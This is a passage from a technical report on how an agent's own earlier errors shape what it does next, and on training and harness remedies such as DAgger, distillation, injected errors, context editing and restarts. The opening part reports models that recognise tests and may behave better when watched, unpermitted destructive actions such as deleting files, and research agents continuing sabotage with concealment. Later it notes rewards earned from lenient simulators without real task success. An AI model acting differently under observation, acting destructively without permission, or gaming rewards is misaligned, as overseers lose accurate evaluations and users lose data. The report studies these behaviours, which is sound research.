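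The models may also have recognised the tests. When asked to tell real deployment records from records produced by the test setup, Mythos Preview was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for Opus 4.6 and 66 percent for Sonnet 4.6. In the resumed runs, Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test 2.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for Opus 4.6 and 3.9 percent for Sonnet 4.6. From a clean start, Mythos Preview mentioned it 12 percent of the time. A model can recognise a test without saying so, and it might behave better when it does. The zero rate of misbehaviour from a clean start is therefore weaker evidence about real use than it appears, and the resumed rates may be too low.

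In a related test, Anthropic researchers collected real internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or stopping jobs. They cut each session just before the destructive action and had both models choose the next action. The new action was destructive in fewer than half of the cases. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the session.

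This test selects the moments at which a model once went wrong, so it measures how often the same situation leads to the same outcome. It does not isolate the effect of earlier misconduct, because the model may have behaved properly up to the point where the session was cut.

### A changed task or a copied pattern

Two of the mechanisms described earlier, inference about the writer and copying, could explain why a record of departures from the assigned goal leads to more of them. Only inference would change what the model takes its task to be, so the two mechanisms should have different effects on what the model says its goal is and on how it handles choices the record does not cover.

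Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal at the end of the runs that combined goal switching with pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with its instructions, whereas GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. Across the models, these statements correlated closely with the drift scores, which suggests that the weaker models had lost track of their task. But the researchers asked only after the drift, so an agent could have inferred the goal it stated from its own record of trades.

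The newer models fit this reading less well. After taking over a run that had drifted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the right goal but did not fully pursue it. Similarly, some reasoning models in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues recognised that a draft was wrong and still followed it.

Arike and colleagues also tested copying directly. They kept the user's messages from the temporary phase but replaced everything the agent had written or received from its tools with random strings. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies in the context. When they replaced the whole phase with one long message that repeated a single token, drift was much lower in almost every case, so the length of the context was not the main cause.

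The random strings show that models imitate the form of their earlier replies, but they are weaker evidence about goals. An agent that answers with nonsense calls no tools and invests nothing, so it gets the maximum drift score even though it is not pursuing the other goal. Most of the correlations between this effect and a model's ordinary drift were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

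In a third test, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continued the other's record. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it did after its own record, while Sonnet bought some wrong stocks, which it had never done after its own. Both records followed the same instructions and ended in nearly the same portfolio, so how the other model wrote or reasoned probably mattered. Most of the individual differences were not significant, and Sonnet still drifted far less than GPT-4o mini with either record.

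Two results from Menon and colleagues are evidence against the simplest form of copying, in which a model repeats earlier orders. The stocks on offer change from quarter to quarter, so a model that makes an inherited drift worse has to judge which new stocks fit the old pattern, which comes close to adopting the other goal. Qwen3-235B also followed the system prompt more reliably than most models when a user's message openly contradicted it, but it was among the models that drifted most when continuing from a record that had already drifted. A general readiness to disobey the system prompt therefore does not explain its drift. A conflict with the prompt is easier to recognise in an explicit instruction than in a record of trades, which shows a different goal without stating it.

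The tests on research agents do not settle the matter either. The inserted records could contain reasoning about compromising the research as well as actions, so a model that continued may have copied the reasoning, inferred that it was an agent with those aims, or both. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 differed greatly in concealment, which suggests that the record alone does not determine how a model responds.

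An experiment could distinguish between the two readings by giving a model either the full record of trades or a one-sentence summary stating that the fund had so far favoured low-emission stocks. If the model mainly infers its task from past trades, the summary should cause much of the same drift as the full record. If it mainly copies them, the summary should have little effect, and drift should grow with the number of recorded trades.

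## Training a model on its own outputs

A corpus cannot supply the right continuation for a context that the model wrote itself, so any method that trains a model on its own outputs needs another way to decide what the model should have written next.

| Method | Who wrote the context | What the model learns to produce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | People | The next token of the reference text | No practice after its own errors |
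| Scheduled sampling | People and the model | The next token of the reference text | The target may not fit the context |
| DAgger | The model | An expert's choice in the same situation | The expert has to judge every situation |
| Sequence-level reward | The model | Outputs with a high score | One score for many tokens |
| On-policy distillation | The model | A stronger model's next-token probabilities | The stronger model has to read every sample |

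### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, changes teacher forcing in one place.

1. The model predicts a token, and the loss compares the prediction with the reference text as usual.
2. A random draw then decides whether the reference token or the model's own token enters the context.
3. Early in training the reference token nearly always wins, and the share of the model's own tokens rises as training continues.

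The model is trained to continue its own text, but the targets still come from the reference. Suppose the reference is "We had a very good time". After "We had a", the model picks "good", which would lead to an acceptable sentence. The next target is the fifth word of the reference, which is also "good", so training makes "We had a good good" more likely. Calderon and colleagues describe such targets as inaccurate and noisy signals, an objection they trace to Xu and colleagues.

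Even a perfect learner would end up with the wrong distribution. Suppose half of the texts in the data are "Yes please" and half are "No thanks", and the model has already learned to begin with each word half of the time. When the model's own first word enters the context, it has no connection with the reference text, so after "Yes" the target is "please" in half of the cases and "thanks" in the other half. If s is the share of contexts that contain the model's own word, the loss is lowest when

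p(please | Yes) = 1 − s/2

With s at 0.5, a quarter of the model's texts would be "Yes thanks" or "No please", which never occur in the data. A model trained with teacher forcing, where s is 0, would produce neither. A small s does little damage. In Schmidt's experiment, replacing about 1 percent of the tokens slightly improved the loss on new sentences.

Scheduled sampling also makes training slower. With teacher forcing, a Transformer can process every position of a text at once, because all the contexts are known in advance. Scheduled sampling requires running the model at least once more to obtain its own tokens.

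### DAgger

DAgger, the procedure that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, keeps the learner's own contexts and replaces the targets.

1. Train a learner on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of these situations.
4. Add the expert's answers to the training data, train again, and return to step 2.

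In the invented coding run from the start of this report, the agent wrongly swaps day and month, and three more tests fail. An expert would label this situation with "undo the last edit". The training data then pair a context that includes the wrong diagnosis with the right next action. Because the learner trains on situations it reaches itself, the linear bound on its errors applies instead of the quadratic one.

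This kind of training requires an expert who can give an answer in any situation, however odd. For ordinary prose, people would have to read millions of half-finished sentences and write the next word of each.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, applied the procedure to a task where the labels take no extra work to obtain. Their model finds the passages needed to answer a question, one at a time, and writes no text. Before each search, it rereads the question and the passages found so far, so a wrong passage stays in its context for every later search.

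The model was trained with teacher forcing, so it had seen only correct passages during training. On questions that needed four passages, its context contained a wrong passage in 70 percent of cases by the third search and 89 percent by the fourth. It found a missing passage 67 percent of the time when its context had no wrong passages, compared with 28 percent when it did. Part of this gap arises because mistakes are more common on hard questions. To measure the effect of the wrong passages themselves, Qiu and colleagues deleted them from the contexts that contained them, which raised the success rate from 20.8 to 32.1 percent.

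They then trained a new version on contexts drawn half from its own searches and half from correct histories. The dataset lists the passages each question needs, so the target was always the earliest passage still missing, whatever mistakes the model had made. In each round, they replaced the model's earlier searches with new ones, whereas DAgger keeps them all.

The two versions did about equally well after clean histories, but after mistakes the new version found a missing passage far more often. Qiu and colleagues also tested synthetic errors by inserting wrong passages into correct histories, in matching numbers, and this closed only about half of the gap. Collecting the model's real mistakes only once closed little more. The rest of the gain came from collecting new mistakes as the model changed, which suggests that a fixed set of errors soon stops resembling the errors a model makes.

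### A reward for the whole output

In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues removed the need for a target at each token. The model writes a complete text, a program gives it a score such as BLEU, and training makes the text more probable if the score is above average and less probable if it is below. In symbols, the weights change in proportion to

(R − b) × the gradient of log p(ŷ | x)

where ŷ is the text that the model wrote for the prompt x, R is its score and b is the average score. The gradient is the change in the weights that raises the probability of ŷ fastest. "We had a good time" would now earn a high score although it lacks one word of the reference. Every token of ŷ follows the model's own earlier tokens, so the model trains in the same conditions in which people use it.

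A single score covers the whole text, so if a 500-token solution fails because of one wrong digit, training makes all 500 tokens less likely, including the correct ones. The effect on the correct tokens averages out only over many samples. Ranzato's group therefore started from a model trained with teacher forcing and let it write a gradually longer final part of each text. The method also needs a score that reflects what people want, which is easy to define for a sum but hard for an essay.

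### A teacher that scores the student's text

On-policy distillation gives the model feedback on every token without a human expert. A small model, the student, writes a text. A stronger model, the teacher, computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in that text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This lowers M(t), the student's error on its own contexts, measured against the teacher's distribution instead of the correct one. Two 2023 papers, by Yuxian Gu and colleagues and by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, introduced versions of this method for large language models.

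This avoids the mismatch in scheduled sampling, because the teacher predicts the next token from the same context as the student. After "We had a good", a competent teacher assigns a high probability to "time".

Calderon and colleagues developed a mixed method called Joint-Teaching, in which the student learns at each training step from either its own text or the teacher's, chosen at random with equal probability. They expected training on the student's texts alone to be unstable, because the student might be learning from text that contains its own mistakes. In their comparison, the mixture produced a better student than either kind of text alone. The student's texts contained only natural errors, but the comparison measured the general quality of its output, so it does not show how much of the gain came from better recovery from errors.

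The teacher has to process every sample, which increases the compute needed for training. Its feedback is also only as good as its own behaviour after an error, so a teacher that follows wrong drafts, as many reasoning models do, would pass that weakness on to the student.

### Reinforcement learning on whole runs

Reinforcement learning extends sequence-level rewards to an agent's whole run. Because the agent then trains on contexts it helped to write, exposure bias in the original sense largely disappears, but the runs in training differ from the runs in use.

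Runs in deployment may be longer than any in training, so the harness has to shorten the context in ways the model has never encountered. They may also involve different tools with unfamiliar error message formats, or kinds of error that the training tasks never produced. For example, if every training task starts with a working network connection, the model never has to recover from a download that stops halfway.

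As a model improves, it also gets less practice at recovering from its mistakes. Suppose a certain mistake occurs in one run in 1,000 early in training. Over 50,000 runs, the model encounters it about 50 times. If the model then improves until the mistake occurs in one run in 100,000, the next 50,000 runs will probably not contain it. Ten million runs by users would still contain about 100 cases.

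Practice with its own unfinished reasoning also does not fully prepare a model to handle a finished solution that failed. Cheng and colleagues found that many reasoning models followed the wrong drafts they were given.

#### Fixed records and live conversations

Wang and colleagues compared training on fixed records of dialogue with training on live conversations. They trained Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on two tasks, tutoring a student in maths and editing a document with a user. In static training, the earlier turns came from the records and the model wrote only its next reply. In interactive training, the model held the whole conversation with a simulated user, another language model that had the correct answer, and received a reward only for the final result.

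| Training | Maths tutoring (accuracy, %) | Document editing (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Static | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Interactive, ordinary simulator | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Interactive, fine-tuned simulator | 91.5 | 34.6 |

Wang and colleagues found that training a model in live conversation with a simulated user improved its maths but made its editing worse than no training, until they fine-tuned the simulated user too. They report that ordinary simulators accept wrong answers too readily or reveal the right one. A model can earn rewards from such a simulator without doing the task well.

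The results are averages of three training runs. The 4.3-point advantage of interactive training with an ordinary simulator is uncertain, because those runs had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The 6.5-point advantage with the fine-tuned simulator is clearer. In editing, the advantage over static training was 0.8 BLEU, well within the variation between runs.

The model trained on its own natural errors, but no real user took part. Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning data as human conversations, yet in the experiments a larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user and generated them. The researchers scored only the final result, so the gain on maths could come from fewer first mistakes as well as from better recovery.

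### Longer demonstrations

Demonstrations can prepare an agent for long runs with fewer resources, because recordings of a strong agent include moments when something went wrong and the agent fixed it. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) tested how much of each demonstration to use. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 59,000 completed runs in which DeepSeek-V3.2 typed commands into a terminal. They kept only the first 4,000 to 16,000 or so tokens of each run, then gave every trained model eight attempts at each task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark.

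| Tokens kept | Training time (hours) | Successful attempts | Successful attempts with recovery from a failure | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 10 | 78 | 61 | 24 |
| 8K | 22 | 97 | 72 | 25 |
| 12K | 35 | 111 | 82 | 29 |
| 16K | 51 | 110 | 83 | 26 |

Longer demonstrations helped only up to 12,000 tokens, and the longest took 43 percent more training time. Most of the improvement came from attempts in which the agent recovered from a failure. Models trained on the shortest demonstrations tended to stop too early. Those trained on the longest worked for longer than necessary, averaging 12.7 steps per successful attempt, compared with 10.8 for the 12,000-token version.

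Dang and colleagues attribute the limit to the variety of late contexts. Two runs of the same task begin alike but have diverged by their hundredth command, so the model has few examples of any particular late situation. They did not test whether exposure bias also contributes. It could, because the late contexts in the data contain a stronger agent's errors, while the student will reach late contexts of its own.

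Their remedy is consistent with both explanations. They first trained on the opening 8,000 tokens of all runs, then continued with the longer parts of only those runs whose later steps were already fairly probable under the new model. With the top three quarters by this measure, the 16,000-token version succeeded in 126 attempts instead of 110. With the top half, it succeeded in 122 and needed 23 percent less training time than ordinary training at that length.

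The choice of runs mattered less than these figures suggest. At 16,000 tokens, training on the half of the runs to which the model assigned the lowest probability led to 120 successes, almost as many as training on the best half. Much of the gain there probably came from training in two stages. The gap was larger at 12,000 tokens, where the best quarter led to 125 successes and the worst quarter to 108. All of these tests used the agents' own runs, with errors that occurred naturally; Dang and colleagues did not inject any.

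### Training with injected errors

A developer can insert errors that the training tasks do not produce. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam and colleagues added wrong answers to the context of multiple-choice questions, either in the model's earlier turns or as a suggestion from the user, and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. They compared this training with plain reinforcement learning on the same questions without the wrong answers. The table gives the average accuracy on three tests of each kind when the context contained three earlier wrong answers.

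| Model | Science and knowledge, plain training | Science and knowledge, injected errors | Social reasoning, plain training | Social reasoning, injected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.5 | 42.8 | 46.3 | 62.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.8 | 46.4 | 24.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 58.4 | 47.3 | 65.2 |

Nam and colleagues report that injected errors raised accuracy, in relative terms, by 43 percent when the wrong answers were in the model's own turns and by 60 percent when they came from the user. However, the averages in the table rise from about 41 to 56 percent, a relative gain of 38 percent rather than 43.

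The 60 percent figure also depends on one bad result for plain training. After plain training, Qwen2.5-3B got only 14 percent of the easier science questions right when a user suggested a wrong answer, down from 72 percent before any training. If plain training had left this score unchanged, the overall gain would have been about 46 percent.

Training with injected errors greatly improved all three models on social reasoning, but it did not improve Qwen3-4B on science and knowledge. On the hardest science questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 41 percent with no wrong answers in the context to 17 percent with three, and it was still about 18 percent after the training.

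The errors in both training and the main tests were synthetic, because the experimenters chose wrong options at random. In the tests with inserted answers, those answers were also always wrong, so the tests would not show whether a model had learned to avoid any answer already in the context.

In a further test, each model answered the same question up to three times, reading its own previous answers but getting no feedback. With these natural errors, the gains nearly vanished. On the hardest science questions, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B each scored 1 point higher than after plain training. Gemma-2-2B scored 8 points higher, which could be chance because the test had only 198 questions. On one of the social tests, the gains were between 0 and 2 points.

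Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model can solve the question. An inserted wrong answer can mislead a model that is otherwise able to solve the question, and training can restore that ability. When a model produces a wrong answer itself, it often cannot solve the question, so ignoring the earlier answer does not help. Training with inserted errors may therefore protect a model mainly against other people's mistakes, or against slips on questions it can normally answer.

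### Starting afresh after a rejected draft

Cheng and colleagues trained a model to abandon a draft after finding an error in it. They chose GPT-OSS-20B, the model that wrong drafts had harmed most, and built the training examples in four steps.

1. Five open-weight reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B, wrote solutions to moderately hard maths problems, and a program checked the final answers.
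2. GPT-OSS-20B reviewed these drafts, and the researchers kept only the reviews that reached the right verdict.
3. For a wrong draft, they joined the review to a correct solution that GPT-OSS-20B had written without any draft. For a right draft, they joined the review to a short statement that reused the answer.
4. They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 examples of each kind with ordinary teacher forcing.

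The method takes its targets from the model's own clean attempts, so it needs no stronger teacher. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with one draft in the context. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of drafts that must be wrong before the training does more good than harm.

| Problem set | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after | Right draft, before | Right draft, after | Break-even share of wrong drafts |
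|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 | 49% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 | 93% |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 70.3 | 44.9 | 81% |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 76.8 | 49.1 | 81% |

The large gain appeared on only one set, which contains ten problems. On every set, the model lost 22 to 28 points when the draft was right. Cheng and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and the use of helpful context, and present the method as a proof of concept.

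The last column shows how the trade-off affects a model that refines its own answers. Without a draft, GPT-OSS-20B answered 41 to 60 percent of these problems incorrectly. If its own drafts were wrong as often, the training would barely change accuracy on AIME 2024 and would lower it on the other three sets. This estimate is rough because the drafts in the tests were real failed attempts by other models, not by GPT-OSS-20B.

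Cheng and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the same maths problems, with a reward only for the final answer. Accuracy after a wrong draft rose by 5.0 points on AIME 2024 and by 1.9 to 4.3 points on the other sets. They conclude that this helps much less than the targeted fine-tuning, but the difference is large only on AIME 2024. Both methods gained 1.9 points on AIME 2025, and fine-tuning was ahead by 1.6 and 3.4 points on the HMMT sets. Neither method brought the model back to its accuracy without a draft on any of the four sets.

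## Editing what an agent reads of its own past

A harness controls what a model reads on each call, so it can change the model's earlier text, whereas training changes how the model responds to that text. The harness can leave out the model's earlier replies, keep only the latest turns, restart a failed task, or replace a failed step with a short note. Developers use these edits as remedies because they work on any model without further training. Researchers can also use them to test causes. If a model does better once its own text is removed from the context, that text was probably doing harm.

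This inference holds only if the edit changes nothing else, but most edits also remove something useful, such as finished work, a diagnosis of what went wrong, or a promise to the user.

| Edit | What the model still reads | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the latest turns | Recent messages and replies | Early instructions and promises |
| Leave out the model's replies | All the user's messages | Results and promises in the replies |
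| New conversation on the same files | The task and the current files | The diagnosis and the reasons for earlier edits |
| Clean restart | The task as the user first set it | All progress, and the knowledge of what failed |
| Rewritten failure record | Everything except the exact failed step | The detail that would reveal the mistake |

### Conversations without the model's replies

On the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues, models did better when the harness kept only the most recent turns. The task suits this sliding window unusually well because a model needs only the latest sum, the next word and the dictionary, so the window removes old errors without removing anything the model needs. It also shortens the context, so we can't tell from the gain alone whether the errors or the length had hurt performance. The prompts to check the previous sum, which had mixed results, left the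 errors in the context.

Real conversations depend on their past in less regular ways. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used conversations between people and chatbots from two public collections. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answered every user message after the first, given either the full history or a shortened one. GPT-5 then judged which of the two answers was better.

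| What the model read besides the current message | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| The latest exchange only | Often about the same |
| All the user's messages and none of the replies | Slightly worse |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The tested model wrote the summaries itself, whereas Şenol supplied a correct account of the conversation in the tracking experiment. Models tended to repeat their earlier replies when they could see them in full, and the summaries shortened the median answer by about a quarter. Leaving a reply out could also keep a mistake from spreading. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. With the earlier reply in its context, the model copied a distance setting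 from the UMAP code into the new code, which introduced a bug. Without the reply, it wrote correct code.

The models lost little because many messages didn't depend on the models' earlier replies. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4 percent of the later user messages could be answered from the current message alone. Others relied only on what the user had said before, as when a user rejected a storage plan and listed new requirements. But some messages made no sense without the earlier reply. One user, for example, asked for citations and then wrote that the second one was not working.

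The experiment provides less evidence about how a model's own words affect it than the paper's title suggests, because the earlier replies in the main test came from the public collections, not from the model under test. When the researchers gave each model its own replies, answers based on the user's messages alone were often about as good as answers based on the full history. The verdicts are also the preferences of another language model, which read the whole conversation before judging and could have been influenced by the old replies. A second version of the judge, which read only the user's messages, gave similar results.

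Models in *Hy-MultiTurn* also tracked a changing state better when they read only the user's messages. The benchmark's design helps explain why removing the models' replies did no harm. It contains 209 Chinese dialogues, each written to have one correct answer. In its sample pricing task, the user states the prices, changes one and then reverses the change. The user's messages therefore contain the whole state, and the model's replies mainly add opportunities for error.

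Agents seldom have this advantage. A coding agent may receive one message from the user at the start and learn everything after that from the results of its own commands. Deleting the commands would leave results with no record of what produced them. Deleting the agent's messages can also erase its promises. Suppose an agent writes that it will keep the old database until the user has checked the new one, and the user replies "Fine". Without its own message, the agent can't tell what the user agreed to, and it may delete the old database. A good summary would preserve the promise, but a window of recent turns would drop it once the conversation grew long enough.

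### Yang's model of retries

When an agent fails a task, the harness can let it try again with the failed attempt still in the context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models the effect with two step error rates. In the first attempt each step fails with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt, the rate rises to ε₁ for all later attempts. If a task has T steps and every step must succeed, the chances of success are

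p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ for the first attempt

p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ for each later attempt

An agent with K attempts can succeed at once or, after a first failure, in one of the K − 1 remaining attempts, so

P(success within K attempts) = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × (1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹)

Yang fits this formula to published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues in which hidden tests check the agent's repair. The *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* by Verdent, which makes a coding agent, gives a success rate of 76.1 percent at the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If the three attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, the agent would have solved 98.6 percent of the tasks. The formula gives 81.2 percent when p₁, the success rate after a failure, is 11.3 percent. Yang assumes eight steps per attempt, which gives a step error rate of 3.4 percent at first and 23.9 percent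 after a failure, or 7.1 times as high.

The number of steps hardly matters, since the ratio would rise only to about 8 even with many more. The important assumption is that the failed attempt caused the whole drop from 76.1 to 11.3 percent. Yang reports that the formula fits with an error below 0.001, but it has one free parameter fitted to a single number, so it would fit any result between 76.1 and 98.6 percent just as closely.

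#### Did the attempts share a context?

Yang states that Verdent's agent made its attempts in the same context, but Verdent writes in its report only that the agent had "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue", and doesn't say whether a later attempt could read an earlier one. Verdent explains the measure by pointing to how developers try a solution, roll it back and try again. Rolling back would restore the code, and could also remove the conversation from the failed attempt.

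Even if the attempts were independent, unequal difficulty would produce a shortfall of this kind. Suppose an agent always solves half of the tasks and solves each of the others 50 percent of the time. Its success rate at the first attempt is 75 percent. Treating all tasks alike, one would expect it to solve

1 − 0.25³ = 98.4 percent

of them within three attempts. The true figure is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5³) = 93.75 percent

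The tasks left after the first attempt are all hard, so later attempts succeed less often even though the agent and its context haven't changed. Adding tasks that the agent can never solve widens the gap between first and later success rates. An agent that always solves 69.3 percent of the tasks, solves another 13.6 percent half of the time and never solves the remaining 17.1 percent would reach 76.1 percent at the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. These match Verdent's figures, and the calculation assumes that failed attempts have no effect on later ones.

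Two more data sets in Yang's paper, from the coding agents USEagent and OpenHands, help in judging how reliable the fit is. According to Yang, both agents started each retry from scratch. The last column below also applies Yang's formula to these data sets.

| Agent | Solved at first attempt | Solved in the end | Expected if independent and equally hard | Success of each later attempt, by Yang's formula |
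|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent | 76.1% | 81.2% (3 attempts) | 98.6% | 11.3% |
| USEagent | 33.2% | 49.5% (5 attempts) | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 44.1% (5 attempts) | 79.0% | 6.5% |

The formula also gives a steep fall after the first failure for USEagent and OpenHands, even though their contexts contained no failed attempt that could have caused it. Yang attributes these two agents' gaps to differences in task difficulty and treats Verdent's gap as a separate case, but nothing in the figures supports that distinction.

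The two explanations imply different results from clearing the context before each retry. Yang calculates that it would let the same three attempts solve 21 percent more tasks, which would bring Verdent to 98.6 percent. If unequal difficulty is the cause, the success rate would stay at 81.2 percent. To find out, an experimenter would have to rerun the tasks an agent failed, both with and without the failed attempt in view. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test on single problems, and wrong drafts lowered the accuracy of most of their models. It is therefore plausible that failed attempts harm coding agents too, but the ratio of 7.1 does not measure that effect.

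### Deleting or rewriting a failed step

A harness can also delete only the step that failed. *Feedback That Backfires*, which found that small models become more likely to repeat a tool call after it fails, compared this edit with several others in complete runs. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, worked on 24 tasks in the simulated office, with at most six steps per task and greedy decoding.

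| What the harness does after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and its error message | 10 | 31% | 29% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 14 | 24% | 17% |
| Deletes the failed step | 8 | 80% | 67% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 8 | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps the call but blocks the model from writing it again | 10 | 8% | 12% |
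| Replaces the call and blocks it | 8 | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed step made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. With greedy decoding, the same context always produces the same output, so a model returned to the context it had before a mistake makes the same mistake again. A run that repeats its first mistake on all six steps has five repeats among six failures, or 83 percent, which is close to the average of 80 percent. If the program sampled its tokens, the model would sometimes choose differently, but it would still have no record of the failure.

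The rewritten record replaces the text of the failed call with a line such as "attempt 1 failed", along with the name of the tool and the kind of error. The program that runs the tools writes this line. In Gumaan's tests on fixed contexts, with six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, this removed an average of 76 percent of the increase in the probability of repeating a failed call. A bare note that the attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call's text rather than from the wording of the diagnosis.

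The model still needs the diagnosis to choose a better call. A description such as "an argument was badly formatted" may be enough when any correct format will do, but it may not be when the mistake lies in one particular value that the model can no longer see. Gumaan expects the rewriting to fail most often in such cases but did not test this separately.

Fewer repeats did not lead to more solved tasks. About 18 percent of the model's actions were ordinary sentences where the harness expected a tool call, and no change to the record of failures could fix those. Blocking repeats also had odd side effects. In one run, a call to write a converted distance into a file failed, and the harness blocked it. The model then made the call four more times in a row, with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. The instruction not to repeat failed calls raised the number of solved tasks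 from 10 to 14, but its effect on repeats was too small to tell from chance. Gumaan does not explain this, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the experiment used only 24 tasks and one very small model.

Rewriting has also only partly worked for larger models. When Cheng and colleagues cleaned up wrong drafts before a reasoning model read them, the model regained only some of its lost accuracy.

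### Restarting a whole task

Restarting a run discards its progress. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) examines when a restart is worth that loss, using 194 runs of a small open-source coding agent on 19 issues in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In the paper's clean restart, the harness restores the original files and context, and the new attempt gets only the calls that remain in the budget.

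Many harnesses leave the decision to a monitor, a program that raises an alarm when a run looks likely to fail. Let q be the chance that the current run would succeed if it continued, and p the chance that a restart would succeed with the remaining calls. Let τ be the share of failing runs for which the monitor raises an alarm, and φ the share of successful runs that it interrupts by mistake. Restarting after every alarm changes the success rate by

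gain = (1 − q) × τ × p − q × φ × (1 − p)

The first term counts failing runs that succeed after a restart. The second counts runs that would have succeeded if the monitor had not stopped them, and that fail after the restart. Suppose half of the runs would succeed and the monitor judges 90 percent of each kind correctly. The gain is then 0.5p − 0.05. If restarts never succeed, the monitor lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points, and if they succeed 80 percent of the time, it raises the rate by 35. The same monitor can therefore help or harm, depending on how often restarts succeed.

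Jain and Vedam estimated the effect of restarting every unfinished run after 16 calls, with 30 calls in total. They recorded five uninterrupted runs of 30 calls for each of seven issues and calculated from these how often a first attempt of 16 calls or a second one of 14 would have succeeded. By their estimate, restarting would raise the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from 82.9 to 85.1 percent and lower that of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 68.6 to 26.3 percent.

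The difference comes from the models' speed. Luna solved most issues in fewer than ten calls, while DeepSeek's successful runs took between 11 and 30, so a cut after 16 calls threw away work that was about to succeed. Luna's gain came from a single run. On one issue, four of its five runs succeeded within nine calls and the fifth was still unsolved after 16. Replacing that one run with a fresh attempt, which had an 80 percent chance, contributed

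1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 2.3 points

to the average over the seven issues, which is the whole gain. On twelve further issues, the restart did not help Luna at all. It had solved seven of them in every run by the fifteenth call. The other five were so hard that only one of 25 runs succeeded, at call 23, which a cut after 16 calls would have prevented. Over all 19 issues, Luna solved 68.2 percent with the restart and 68.4 percent without it.

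Restarting makes sense when a run ends by itself with budget left, for example after three invalid tool requests in a row with half of its calls unused. On four of the hard issues, with 60 calls in total, replayed runs of 30 calls each solved 9 percent and a single run of 60 calls solved 5 percent. The difference came entirely from using the calls left over when a run ended early, and interrupting runs that were still working added nothing.

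#### A new conversation on the same files

The restarts above change both the text and the files, so they cannot show whether the text did harm. Jain and Vedam changed only the text in another experiment with Luna on the same four issues. Twenty runs continued as usual. In another twenty, the harness left the files as they were but started a new conversation after three invalid tool requests, giving the model the original issue and a short list of the changes it had made.

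The harness had to start a new conversation in 18 of the 20 runs, and none of the 20 solved its issue, compared with one of the 20 ordinary runs. These samples are too small to show much about the effect on the success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 15. Starting new conversations did stop invalid requests from ending runs, as they had in 90 percent of the ordinary runs. The agents then worked until they had used all 60 calls, and their runs cost 57 percent more.

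Luna had solved these issues in only one of its 40 earlier runs, so editing its history had little success to recover. The wrong code edits also stayed in the files. Starting a new conversation on faulty code also made little difference in Cuadron and Gupta's coding chains, where agents solved far more of their requests. For coding agents, the damage to the files seems to matter more than the record of how it happened, so a harness that clears only the record leaves the larger problem in place.

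### Errors that memory carries into later tasks

Most agents start a new task with an empty record. Some harnesses give them a memory that stores text from earlier tasks and adds relevant parts to later contexts. The memory may hold complete runs, or rules that a model has drawn from them, such as "look for cups in the kitchen cabinets first". A wrong rule can then influence tasks that began long after the mistake.

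*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared several kinds of memory in three simulated environments, for household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. The agents ran on three open-weight models, and each updated its memory over ten rounds of training tasks before attempting new ones. The averages below cover the nine combinations of model and environment. The first is calculated from the published results for ReAct, a standard agent with no memory of other tasks.

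| What the harness keeps between tasks | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Earlier runs | 53.5% |
| Rules drawn from earlier runs | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Earlier runs, with guidance written anew for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

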